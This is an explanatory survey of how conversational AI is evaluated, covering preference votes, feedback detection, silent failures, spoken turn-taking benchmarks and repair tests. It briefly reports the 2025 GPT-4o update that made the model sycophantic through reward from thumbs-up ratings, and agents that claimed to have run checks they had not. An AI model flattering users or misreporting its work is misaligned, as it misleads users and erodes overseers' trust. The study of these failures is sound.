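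This variety exposed faults that a cleaner test might miss. GPT Realtime 1.5 answered about 20% of non-English prompts in English. Poor content caused 23% of failures on the first turn and 43% from the eleventh turn onwards, so a vote on the first reply is a poor guide to a long conversation. One model's most popular voice had a win rate 30 percentage points higher than its least popular voice.

Both replies start at the same moment so that a faster system can't win on speed. This makes the comparison of content fairer, but the votes therefore can't measure how much slow replies annoy people.

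Voters can't always check facts. In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with fact checks on more than two million claims, with the checks weighted at 25% by default. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that the checks cover claims that can be verified on the web, and acknowledges that the process is "very pedantic". The weight is a choice about how much accuracy should count relative to preference, which the votes can't determine.

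That month, Arena also began publishing automatic scores for models still waiting for votes. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the scores come from models based on millions of users' preferences. The scores save time, but they probably favour the same qualities that voters wrongly reward.

### Voters become harder to please

Comparisons have one clear advantage over ratings, which can fall as users get pickier even when the models stay the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only models that hadn't changed. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, but for the same pair of models their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024.

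In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat, and people were more likely to reject both models.

A change in who was voting doesn't fully explain this, because the trend also appeared among votes from the same network address. Harder questions might have contributed. The researchers didn't have the text of the prompts, but the rise remained after they controlled for language, difficulty tags and other features. The most likely explanation is that better models had raised people's expectations.

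The same drift could affect star ratings and thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. A chatbot whose average rating fell from 4.2 last year to 4.0 this year may be as good as before. Developers can check by keeping an old model in the test and seeing whether its ratings have fallen too. Chen and colleagues did something similar with Arena's data. They used votes on other models to estimate the monthly drift and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

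### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update passed. Tests on prepared prompts generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the results suggested that users liked the new version.

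None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. The main warning came from staff who tried the model, some of whom said it "felt" slightly off. The company went with the favourable results it had over these testers' impressions.

The update also used user feedback in training, through a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so the model learned to produce replies that people would approve of. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the new reward, so it may not have been the main cause.

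In an earlier statement quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records how someone felt on reading a reply. If a user asks whether to quit their job tomorrow, an enthusiastic "yes" may get more approval than a question about their savings. The user will learn which reply was better only months later, when they are unlikely to change the rating.

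If a dialogue system booked a ticket to the wrong city, its developer could find out from the booking record or a refund request. Bad personal advice leaves no such record, so a specific test for sycophancy matters more. OpenAI said it would add such a test to its release process and would block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

### Signs of dissatisfaction in the next message

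Most users never press a feedback button, so researchers have tried to infer their opinions from what they type next. *TRACE* (2026) looks for rephrased questions, repetition, negative language and abrupt changes of subject. It also treats sudden abandonment as an explicit sign of dissatisfaction, with the same weight as a thumbs-down, although satisfied users may also leave suddenly.

*Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a paper on programmers' conversations with coding assistants, also uses a doubtful rule. It counts an assistant's apology as evidence that the user had just complained, so an assistant that apologises too readily would appear to have unhappier users. More sensibly, the rules allow "cannot judge" when a programmer pastes in a new error without comment.

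In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) checked how well a language model could find feedback in users' messages. They labelled every user message after the first in each of 108 real conversations, marking praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing, pointing out an error, correcting it and asking for missing information. Two of the researchers agreed fairly well on whether a message contained any feedback (kappa = 0.70).

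GPT-4o-mini did much worse. Only 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found only 35.9% of all the messages that contained feedback. On an easier set of short excerpts, all of which contained feedback, it found 69.2%. A developer who tested the detector only on such excerpts would have greatly overestimated how well it works.

The categories are also broad. "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" counts as negative feedback, though the user may have been happy with the plot and wanted one more thing. Praise is unreliable too, since Liu, Zhang and Choi noticed that users often praised a model for going along with an inappropriate request.

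These labels show what an outside reader could see in a message. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used a harder standard. They tried to detect from a ChatGPT user's next message whether the user had marked the previous reply as dissatisfying. Of the 824 messages they studied, from 107 conversations, 17.8% followed a marked reply.

Their score is roughly the share of flagged messages that came from dissatisfied users, averaged over stricter and looser settings of the detector. Random guessing would score 17.8%.

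| Detector | Chatbot's reply only | User's next message only | User's previous and next messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, trained on the labels | 32.0% | 33.1% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.1, with two examples | 18.9% | 26.1% | 26.0% |
| Anomaly detector (LOF with OpenAI embeddings) | 26.2% | 20.0% | 32.8% |

Even the best detectors would raise many false alarms. BERT-small also did almost as well without seeing the user's reaction, so it may mainly have learned which replies tend to disappoint people.

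The anomaly detector, which looks for unusual messages, improved a lot when it could see the user's previous message. For example, one user asked for an Instagram bio for a shop that sold Apple Watches, got a flowery one and wrote only "SHORTER". The change from a full request to a single word suggests annoyance, though the word alone could mean many things. With so few messages, the scores varied by several points between random splits of the data, so the differences between the best detectors mean little.

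### Users who leave without complaining

All of these detectors depend on the user's next message. If a bad reply makes someone close the window, Saito and colleagues' method has nothing to classify, and the most annoyed users may be the most likely to leave. Other users stay silent because they haven't noticed the mistake.

Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to estimate how many failures users don't complain about in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 by people given free access to ChatGPT. The model flagged some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the flagged conversations the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the user clearly did, and the other 9% were mixed.

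Failures were often silent, meaning the user didn't complain, partly because most of the conversations had only one user message and left no room for a complaint. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were silent. The most common silent failure was the "walkaway", where the user left abruptly. In others, a plausible reply addressed the wrong goal, or the user accepted a confident false answer.

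I would treat these percentages as rough, since neither the users nor independent human raters confirmed them.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 labelled whether and how conversations had failed. Their labels agreed well when both models worked from the same summary of possible warning signs (kappa 0.84), but less well when they worked from the conversations themselves (0.62). The labels also depend on a strict definition of failure, which can include answering without asking a clarifying question.

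Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still silent. The comparison involved no new users, though, so it can't show whether people now complain more readily.

Because users don't report every failure, a system can receive fewer complaints than another while failing more often. Suppose two systems each have 1,000 conversations. System A fails in 200, and a quarter of those users complain, producing 50 complaints. System B fails in 300, but its mistakes are harder to notice, so only a tenth of those users complain, producing 30. A developer who trained systems to reduce complaints could end up with one like B.

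Arena's newer ranking of agents, which carry out longer tasks with software tools, relies on behaviour instead of pairwise votes. Arena assigns a model to each session at random, so differences in users should even out, and then compares each model's average results with the average across models. The first version, which Arena revised in November 2026, used five signals:

- whether the user finally approved or disapproved of the work
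- whether praise outnumbered complaints
- whether the user accepted the agent's attempt to fix a mistake they had pointed out
- how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist.

The third signal counts it as a failure when a user gives up after a correction, so it captures some of the people who leave silently. The last two signals don't depend on the user's opinion. But random assignment can't reveal a mistake that the user never noticed. In October 2026, Arena reported that even the leading agents sometimes claimed to have run checks that they hadn't. A user who believed such a claim might well approve the work.

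To find these failures, developers can inspect a random sample of conversations, including those that ended without complaint, and compare what the system said with what it did. They can also contact a random sample of users later, once they have had time to find out whether the answer worked. For a train booking, the day after the journey would be a good time to ask.

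## How is smooth turn-taking in speech measured?

In a text chat, the end of a turn is usually clear because the user presses a key to send the message. A spoken system has to detect it from sound. If it waits too long, the user may wonder whether it heard them, and if it starts too soon, it talks over them. Evaluators measure both kinds of mistake from recordings.

### How people time their turns

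Conversation analysts use the term "transition-relevance place" for a point where a change of speaker is legitimate. In "A train to Austin on Friday, please," there is one after "Austin", "Friday" and "please", because the request could be complete at each point. A speaker "holds the floor" until someone else takes over.

Silence alone doesn't show that a turn is over. A user might say "A train to Austin", stop to think, and then add "on Friday". Overlapping speech isn't always a problem either. A listener who says "uh-huh" is giving a backchannel, a short signal of attention that doesn't try to take the turn. A listener who says "No, Austin" while the system is halfway through offering a train to Boston is interrupting, because they take the turn before the system reaches a suitable place to stop.

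Researchers describe the timing of a change of speaker with one number:

offset = time the next speaker starts − time the previous speaker stops

A positive offset is a gap and a negative one is an overlap. If the user stops speaking at 3.00 seconds, a system that starts at 3.20 has an offset of +0.20 seconds, and one that starts at 2.85 has an offset of −0.15 seconds. The second system overlaps only the end of "please", after the user has already given the city and the day, so the change of speaker is smooth despite the negative offset. An offset of −1 second might be a problem because the system could be talking over "Friday".

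People can take turns smoothly because they predict where a turn will end. *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) cites research showing that the offsets between human turns cluster around 200 milliseconds (ms), and that listeners use words, grammar and intonation to anticipate the end of a turn.

### TurnBench

In *TURNBENCH*, Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026) recorded 154 conversations between pairs of voice actors, about 30 hours in total. The conversations were casual, task-oriented, instructional, collaborative, argumentative or narrative. Three annotators labelled each stretch of speech, and the researchers kept a label only if at least two annotators chose it and agreed on its start and end to within 0.2 seconds. Agreement between annotators was high, with a kappa of 0.78.

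With interruptions excluded, the next speaker started a median of 151 ms before the current turn ended. The usual figure is 200 ms after the end, and the difference is probably because these conversations contained a lot of overlap. The next speaker started before the current one finished in 64% of all speaker changes, compared with 43% in Switchboard, an older collection of telephone calls. When people waited for silence, the median gap was almost the same in both collections (380 and 360 ms).

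To take the test, a system lists the moments when it decides that a turn has ended. The scoring works as follows:

- A decision is a hit if it comes between 0.25 seconds before the real end of a turn and 3 seconds after it.
- If there is no decision in that window, the turn is a miss.
- A decision during a pause is a false alarm if the same speaker then carries on. Several decisions in one pause count once.
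- The scorer ignores decisions at any other time.

Recall is the share of real turn endings that the system detects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of pauses that it wrongly identifies as turn endings.

Suppose the user says "A train to Austin", pauses from 1.5 to 2.2 seconds, and finishes with "on Friday, please" at 4.0 seconds. A decision at 1.8 seconds is a false alarm. Decisions at 3.8 and 4.4 seconds are both hits, with delays of −0.2 and +0.4 seconds. A decision at 3.6 seconds is too early to count, so the turn is a miss unless the system makes another decision in time.

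The table shows results for seven of the 14 systems.

| System | Recall | False alarms | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAP, which predicts who will be speaking next | 84.5% | 5.5% | 368 ms |
| SmartTurn v3 | 75.2% | 4.7% | 1,017 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1,234 ms |
| OpenAI Realtime, meaning-based detection | 30.3% | 1.8% | 793 ms |
| Moshi | 23.3% | 4.4% | 702 ms |
| OpenAI Realtime, silence-based detection | 95.5% | 52.5% | 282 ms |
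| Simple loudness detector | 71.8% | 63.2% | −117 ms |

The loudness detector came closest to human timing, but only because it reacted to almost any dip in volume. OpenAI's silence-based detector found nearly every end of a turn but also raised a false alarm in half of the pauses. VAP was the strongest system with an acceptable false-alarm rate, but it was still about half a second later than people.

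The delays in the table aren't all comparable. VAP only has to detect the end of a turn, while Gemini and Moshi have to start talking, so their delays include the time it takes to produce a reply. Jiang and colleagues also tested Gemini and Moshi by playing them one side of a recorded conversation, so the speaker couldn't react to anything the model said.

The scoring window, which opens 250 ms before the end of a turn, is also too narrow for human timing. Across all changes of speaker, including interruptions, people started a median of 281 ms before the end of the other speaker's turn. More than half of those starts would therefore come before the window opens, so a system that copied human timing exactly would lose recall.

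The second part of TurnBench tests whether a system can detect interruptions without mistaking backchannels for them. The two sound alike at first, so systems that decide quickly make more mistakes. OpenAI's silence-based detector responded in 184 ms and caught 99% of interruptions, but it also reacted to 46% of the backchannels and other sounds it should have ignored. VAP caught 94.5% of interruptions with a false-alarm rate of 10.7%, but took 994 ms to respond. That may be fast enough, since people who were interrupted kept talking for a median of 1.48 seconds before stopping.

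### The Full-Duplex-Bench series

A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time, so evaluators can test how it behaves while the user is talking. Lin, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Duplex-Bench*, introduced the most widely used measure, the takeover rate:

takeover rate = samples in which the system takes the turn / all samples

Silence and backchannels don't count as taking the turn, and any other speech does. Whether a high rate is good depends on the scenario.

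| Scenario | Samples | Desired takeover rate |
|---|---|---|
| The user pauses in the middle of a turn | 353 | Low |
| The user talks at length and the system should only listen | 55 | Low |
| The user finishes a turn | 119 | High |
| The user interrupts | 200 | High |

A system that replied to every sound would get perfect takeover rates in the last two scenarios and the worst possible rates in the first two, so an average over all four would be meaningless. *D2* (2026), a paper on newer full-duplex models, subtracts the rate for pauses from 100 so that a higher number is always better. Its pause scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of Lin and colleagues.

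The benchmark also compares the timing of the system's backchannels with that of people's. An average of 59 listeners responded to each recording, and their responses show where backchannels are most natural. The score measures the distance between the system's and the listeners' distributions of backchannels over time, from 0 for identical timing to 1 for no overlap.

*FULL-DUPLEX-BENCH V1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) plays one of four kinds of speech while the system is talking: the user interrupting, the user giving a backchannel, the user speaking to someone else, or another person talking in the background. The main timing measure is stop latency, the time from the start of this speech until the system stops speaking. A language model also classifies what the system does next, for example whether it answers the new speech or resumes what it was saying.

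| System | Stops after an interruption | Stops after a backchannel | Answers interruptions | Answers background speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 0.23 s | 0.21 s | 78% | 93% |
| Freeze-Omni | 1.42 s | 0.66 s | 72% | 63% |
| Moshi | 1.16 s | 0.42 s | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini Live | 2.20 s | 0.66 s | 33% | 70% |
| Nova Sonic | 2.25 s | 0.64 s | 24% | 1% |

GPT-4o looks best on real interruptions. But it stopped just as quickly for "uh-huh", and it answered background speech even more often than interruptions, so it was probably reacting to any voice. Nova Sonic had the opposite problem and talked through most interruptions. These are early models, but the trade-off remains in newer ones.

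Stop latency can also mislead on its own. Nova Sonic stopped an average of 0.64 seconds after a backchannel, which looks like a mistake, but it went on with its answer in 98% of cases.

The first two versions of Full-Duplex-Bench use prepared recordings. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025), a spoken language model plays the user and talks to the system over several turns. It works through a series of goals, such as asking for a table and then giving the number of guests, at either a slow pace or a fast one, where it interrupts more readily. Another language model then scores the timing of each change of speaker from 1 to 5. Scores for all three systems tested tended to fall as the conversations went on, which a single-turn test couldn't have shown.

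*Instruct-FD* (2026) criticises this simulated user for making results harder to reproduce and for limiting the test to what existing models can do.

### Accuracy, speed and silence

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds tasks that require tools, such as searching for flights. It tests six systems on the same 100 recordings of 12 people speaking naturally, with hesitations and pauses. A task counts as completed if the system makes exactly the right tool calls with the right details. The benchmark measures delay from the end of the user's speech to the start of the actual answer.

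| System | Tasks completed | Replied at all | Delay before answer | Started before the user finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 96% | 6.89 s | 13.5% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 78% | 4.25 s | 19.2% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 92% | 7.26 s | 14.1% |
| Separate speech recognition, language model and voice | 45% | 100% | 10.12 s | 33.0% |
| Grok | 43% | 94% | 6.65 s | 25.5% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 96% | 8.40 s | 47.9% |

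No system was best at everything. GPT-Realtime completed the most tasks and interrupted least, but Gemini Live 3.1 answered more than two and a half seconds sooner. The system built from separate parts always replied but was by far the slowest.

Gemini Live 3.1 said nothing in 22 of the 100 scenarios. In 86% of those silent cases it had still used its tools, so a customer could have had an order changed without being told. It failed to speak in 46.7% of the hard scenarios and in none of the easy ones. Its average response delay of 4.25 seconds covers only the scenarios where it replied, so it leaves out many of the hardest requests.

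A system's response time depends on whether it is measured to the first word or to the answer. Ultravox started speaking after 3.88 seconds on average, sooner than any other system, but 88% of its responses began with a filler such as "Let me check on that", and the answer came after 8.40 seconds. A filler may make the wait more pleasant, but a developer who measured only the time to the first word would reward a system for using one whether or not it did.

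### τ-voice

Sierra's τ-voice paper, from March 2026, measures timing and task success in the same conversations. It turns 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench into phone calls from a simulated caller with a synthetic voice. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. Voice systems from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31%, 49% and 51% with clean audio. In realistic conditions, with varied accents, background noise and callers who interrupted or coughed, their scores fell to 26%, 35% and 38%.

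Much of the gap between text and voice has causes other than timing. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason at length before answering, completed only 54% of the tasks, barely more than the best voice system did with clean audio. The voice systems also often misheard names and email addresses, even when the caller spelled them out. Sierra has since reported a score of 67% for the best voice system.

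Another test on the shop tasks shows more clearly how turn-taking affects scores. Sierra kept the audio clean but made the caller interrupt, give backchannels, cough and speak to other people. Google's score fell from 45% to 33% and OpenAI's from 71% to 57%, while xAI's rose from 48% to 52%. The rise may be due to chance, since four points is only about five tasks.

The table shows how the systems handled timing in realistic conditions. Delay is the average of the time to reply and the time to stop when interrupted. Responsiveness is the average of how often a system replied to the caller and how often it stopped when interrupted. Selectivity is how often a system correctly ignored backchannels, coughs and speech meant for someone else.

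| System | Delay | Responsiveness | Interruptions per 100 turns | Selectivity | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14 s | 69% | 21 | 54% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 0.90 s | 100% | 14 | 6% | 35% |
| xAI | 1.15 s | 83% | 84 | 57% | 38% |

OpenAI's system was quick and interrupted least, but it reacted to almost everything it should have ignored. xAI's system interrupted the caller nearly once per turn but completed the most tasks. Sierra acknowledges that its simulated caller is more patient than real people, and a real customer might have hung up.

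### Conflicting definitions

Benchmarks differ in how they separate backchannels from turns. If a listener says "yeah, totally" in 0.9 seconds while someone else is talking, the first Full-Duplex-Bench counts it as a takeover because it allows a backchannel only one word. *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a turn because it lasts longer than 0.8 seconds. TurnBench's annotators could call it a backchannel regardless of its length, if the listener wasn't trying to take the floor.

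Short replies cause the opposite problem. In the train dialogue, the system's last turn is the single word "Booked". It would probably take less than a second to say, so the first Full-Duplex-Bench would classify it as a backchannel and record that the system had failed to take its turn.

Definitions of interruption differ just as much. Version 3 of Full-Duplex-Bench counts any start before the user has finished, even by a few milliseconds. By that rule, more than half of the smooth changes of speaker in TurnBench would count as interruptions. Fukuda and colleagues allow an overlap of up to 0.4 seconds, which is closer to how people behave. The strict rule is more reasonable for requests to a machine, where an early start often means that the system mistook a pause for the end of the user's turn. But the interruption count alone doesn't show which early starts were mistakes of this kind and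 which were well-timed replies.

*A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) warns that FD-Bench and Full-Duplex-Bench, despite their similar names, are separate series by different teams. A developer comparing "interruption" scores from two papers therefore needs to check which benchmark and version each paper used.

### Slow replies that averages hide

Suppose one system always replies after 0.8 seconds. Another replies after 0.5 seconds in 95 of 100 turns and after 6.5 seconds in the other five. Both have a mean delay of 0.8 seconds, and the second has the lower median. But its users would regularly sit through a silence long enough to make them say "Hello?", and the late reply could then overlap with their speech.

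Systems with similar mean delays before replying can differ in how much those delays vary. In version 1.5 of Full-Duplex-Bench, Gemini and Moshi had nearly the same mean delay when nobody interrupted them (1.71 and 1.67 seconds), but Gemini's standard deviation was 0.54 seconds and Moshi's was 1.32. Reporting the 95th or 99th percentile would show this difference, although a test with 100 samples has too few slow replies to estimate the 99th percentile well.

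Measures of delay may leave out the slowest replies. In TurnBench, a decision more than 3 seconds late counts as a miss, so it lowers recall but doesn't affect the median delay. Most of the other benchmarks also average delays only over the turns that a system took. In Fukuda and colleagues' tests of Japanese conversation, J-Moshi had a shorter mean delay than LLM-jp-Moshi (1.90 seconds versus 2.26) but replied to far fewer of the completed turns (31.5% versus 84.0%). Delay is therefore hard to interpret without the share of turns that got a reply.

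### Languages, settings and conversation history

Most timing benchmarks use only English, often from a single kind of conversation. M3-DuplexBench covers English and Japanese, and both casual chat and question answering. J-Moshi's takeover rate at the end of a turn rose from 31.5% in chat to 77.9% in question answering, perhaps because a question makes it obvious that a reply is due. But the chat was recorded from real people and the questions were synthetic speech, so the type of conversation may not explain the whole difference. The Japanese and English systems were also different models, so it is hard to tell how much the language affects the results.

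TurnBench gives clearer evidence about the effect of conversation type because its recording conditions were the same throughout. Recall for turn endings was fairly stable across types, ranging from 82% to 88% for VAP. But every system tested on interruptions raised more false alarms in casual conversation than in arguments. Casual talk is full of backchannels, so a developer who tested a companion chatbot on debates would underestimate how often it stops when no one is interrupting.

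Earlier turns also affect the results. Fukuda and colleagues compared how often each model spoke at the end of a turn with how often it spoke during a pause, where a larger difference is better. For Moshi, the difference was only 2.5 percentage points when it heard a turn on its own, but 54 points when it had both sides of the earlier conversation. Testing it only on isolated turns would have made Moshi seem barely able to tell the end of a turn from a pause.

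Talking Turns, a 2025 evaluation by Arora and colleagues, uses a judge model instead of fixed time limits. According to *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems*, this model was trained on the Switchboard telephone calls and scores how closely a system's speaking, pausing and backchannels match what people would do. The score is therefore based on real behaviour, but Lin and colleagues doubt that a judge trained on one collection would work well on other kinds of dialogue.

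### Timing scores and users' experience

Faster replies aren't necessarily closer to human timing. Fukuda and colleagues measured the difference between when a system replied and when the person in the recording had replied. In English chat, Moshi-RL replied after 0.58 seconds on average and BayLing-Duplex after 1.67 seconds, yet their average errors were almost the same, at 1.47 and 1.42 seconds. Moshi-RL often replied too early, while BayLing-Duplex presumably replied too late.

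Shamsaie and Modarressi argue that the right delay depends on what the speaker wants. In their recordings, people replied within a second to 78% of turns that called for an immediate answer, but to only 12% of those that invited thought and 7% of rhetorical ones. Their benchmark, TACT, therefore compares a system with what people do in the same kind of situation:

penalty = sum over time of weight × (share of people who have started − system)²

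Here "system" is 1 if the system has started speaking by that moment and 0 if it hasn't. One second after a turn that invites thought, 12% of people have started speaking. Before weighting, a system that is already talking adds (0.12 − 1)² = 0.77 to the penalty, and one still silent adds (0.12 − 0)² = 0.01. The weights make errors count more at the times that matter most for that kind of turn.

Scoring 11 systems under TACT instead of rules like those of the first Full-Duplex-Bench changed their ranking considerably. Moshi, which had ranked second because it replied so fast, fell to tenth. The slower, more reflective version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live rose from seventh to second.

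Shamsaie and Modarressi then had five raters judge 1,280 episodes and compared the averages for 88 combinations of system and condition. TACT correlated with these judgements at 0.81, compared with 0.46 for the older rules and 0.39 for delay alone. This is promising, but the researchers were testing their own score, which they had fitted only to English speech. In version 2 of Full-Duplex-Bench, the language model's timing scores correlated with human annotators' scores at 0.61.

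Neither result shows how the timing felt to the person in the conversation. In the Speech Agent Arena, users tended to prefer quicker systems, but that comparison didn't isolate the effect of timing. In a better test, people would rate conversations with the same system at different delays, including an occasional very long one. If their ratings barely changed between 0.4 and 0.8 seconds but dropped sharply after one six-second silence, developers would know to work on the rare long delays first.

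## How is recovery from a misunderstanding tested?

Conversation analysts use the word "repair" for the ways people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. In 1977, Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks described how repair works. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) applies their ideas to language models.

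A repair has three parts. The trouble source is whatever caused the difficulty, the initiation signals that there is a problem, and the completion solves it. The trouble source doesn't have to be a mistake, since a listener may ask for a name to be repeated even if the speaker said it correctly. Either the speaker of the trouble source or the listener can initiate the repair, and either can complete it.

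| Who initiates | Who completes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | The user says, "A train to Boston, no, Austin." |
| Listener | Speaker | The system asks, "To where?" and the user says, "Austin." |
| Speaker | Listener | The user can't remember the name of the Texan capital, and the system suggests Austin. |
| Listener | Listener | The user asks for Friday the 12th, and the system says that Friday is the 13th. |

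In most situations, people prefer speakers to repair their own words.

In the train dialogue, the trouble source is "Austin" in the user's first turn. The system's offer of a train to Boston reveals that it misunderstood. The user then initiates the repair with "No" and completes it with "Austin". Analysts call this third-position repair because the original speaker clarifies after hearing the reply. (One could also treat "Boston" as the trouble source, in which case the user is a listener correcting the system.) If the system had asked "Austin or Boston?", it would have initiated a second-position repair.

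Evaluators can split recovery into parts and measure each one separately.

| Part of recovery | What to check in a train booking |
|---|---|
| Noticing trouble | Does the system realise that it may have the wrong city? |
| Asking a useful question | Does it ask about the city, or only say "Please repeat that"? |
| Applying a correction | Is the next offer for a train to Austin? |
| Keeping the correction | Is the ticket still to Austin after the user has chosen a seat? |
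| Resisting a false correction | If the user wrongly says that the 9:40 runs only on Saturdays, does the system hold its ground? |
| Turns spent | How many turns does the repair add? |

None of the tests below covers all six.

### Breakdown detection

In the Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenges, programs compete to detect trouble in conversations. Annotators label each system turn according to whether the conversation would be easy to continue, difficult to continue smoothly, or difficult to continue at all, and the programs try to predict these labels. A conversation can become difficult to continue when, for example, an assistant says that it's nice to go shopping alone and, two turns later, that it's fun to go shopping with somebody.

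The fifth challenge, from 2020, had 15 to 30 annotators for each turn. Ghassel, Li and Zhu (2025), in *Detect, Explain, Escalate*, used its data to test language models, counting a turn as a breakdown if at least half of the annotators saw a definite or possible one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B tied for the best accuracy in English, at 85.5%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best in Japanese, at 89.0%. These scores come from a random tenth of the data, which in English is only about 200 turns, so the margin of error there is roughly five percentage points. The best score on the full English set was 84.0%.

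Mayr and colleagues got much worse results on the same challenge. GPT-4o classified 66.9% of the English turns correctly with their prompt and 65.2% with an earlier prompt from Ghassel's team, while Ghassel and colleagues report 81.4% for GPT-4o with a simple prompt. Neither paper explains the gap. It matters because Mayr and colleagues' precision and recall imply that about 65% of the English turns were breakdowns, so a program that called every turn a breakdown would have been almost as accurate as GPT-4o was in their test.

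All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may well do better.

Detecting that a turn caused a breakdown is also easier than identifying why. When Mayr and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name the types of error in 2,200 Japanese breakdowns, its list exactly matched the annotators' in 18.8% of cases and shared at least one type in 53.4%. A system that detects a breakdown but misidentifies the cause may apologise and then ask about the wrong thing.

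Breakdown detection judges a turn the system has already produced, while forecasting tries to predict from the first part of a conversation whether the whole conversation will fail. *TRACER* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) forecasts failure in task-oriented systems by tracking details such as the destination and date. It measures how many required details the system has filled in, how often recorded details change, and whether they conflict with what the user says. The paper reports useful signs of failure in the first quarter of a dialogue, but its measure of conflict can also rise when a user changes their mind.

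Clear evidence of failure may come late in a conversation. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, had three language models rate how relevant each turn of a failed conversation was to the failure. In BETOLD, a collection of appointment-booking calls, only 5.4% of turns were highly relevant, and the first of them came 84% of the way through on average. Failure can still be forecast earlier, because a forecast can use weak signs that no judge would call highly relevant. But a system that waited for clear evidence would often have few turns left to recover.

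### Asking instead of guessing

A system that knows it has missed something should ask. Huang, Xu and colleagues (*Pardon?*, 2026) used two sets of 1,000 spoken questions and answers to test seven models that take audio as input. They made two altered versions of each recording. One had noise over the words that contained the answer, which made the question impossible to answer. The other had noise over an unimportant word such as "the", which left the answer clear.

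In one recording, a speaker says, "Boston is my favorite city." With "Boston" masked, the models still named a city when asked which one the speaker liked most.

A model got 1 point for identifying what was missing and asking for it, half a point for a general refusal such as "I don't know", and nothing for a guess. The researchers combined this repair score with accuracy on the answerable versions:

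combined score = 2 × accuracy × repair / (accuracy + repair)

This is a harmonic mean, so a model needs to do well on both to score highly. The table gives scores out of 100 for three of the models. WDYL contains short conversational recordings, and SLUE-SQA-5 contains longer ones with more difficult audio.

| Model | WDYL accuracy | WDYL repair | WDYL combined | SLUE accuracy | SLUE repair | SLUE combined |
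|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5 | 63.0 | 77.2 | 65.7 | 11.2 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 25.4 | 39.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 53.5 | 5.4 | 9.8 |

Qwen2.5-Omni answered most of the clear WDYL questions correctly but almost never indicated that a word was missing. Gemini scored highest on WDYL, but its repair score fell by more than 50 points on the harder recordings. Answering "I don't know" to every masked question would give a model a repair score of 50, which is higher than GPT-4o's on either set.

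The scoring is a little harsh. In the published examples, the model hears a recording of two other people and then answers a question about it. It can't ask those people to repeat themselves, so "the recording doesn't say" seems a good reply, but it probably earns only half a point. The models were also told to answer, with no mention of asking questions. Masking a longer stretch of audio improved most models' scores, which suggests that they often missed short gaps.

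Unclear requests can cause the same kind of trouble in text. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 98 of τ-bench's customer-service tasks, making 588 test conversations. Half contained an ambiguous request, such as one where "that one" could refer to several things, and the rest contained a request for something the agent couldn't do. The first three messages were fixed, and the agent then had to continue with a simulated customer.

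The agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, succeeded in almost none of the ambiguous cases and in about 20% of the unsupported ones. But to pass an ambiguous case, an agent had to file an internal error report as well as complete the customer's task, and its instructions never mentioned such reports. An agent that asked "Which one do you mean?" and then completed the task correctly would still have failed without the report. The near-zero score is therefore very weak evidence about whether the agents could recover. The unsupported cases are a fairer test, because the instructions did briefly mention transferring customers to a person.

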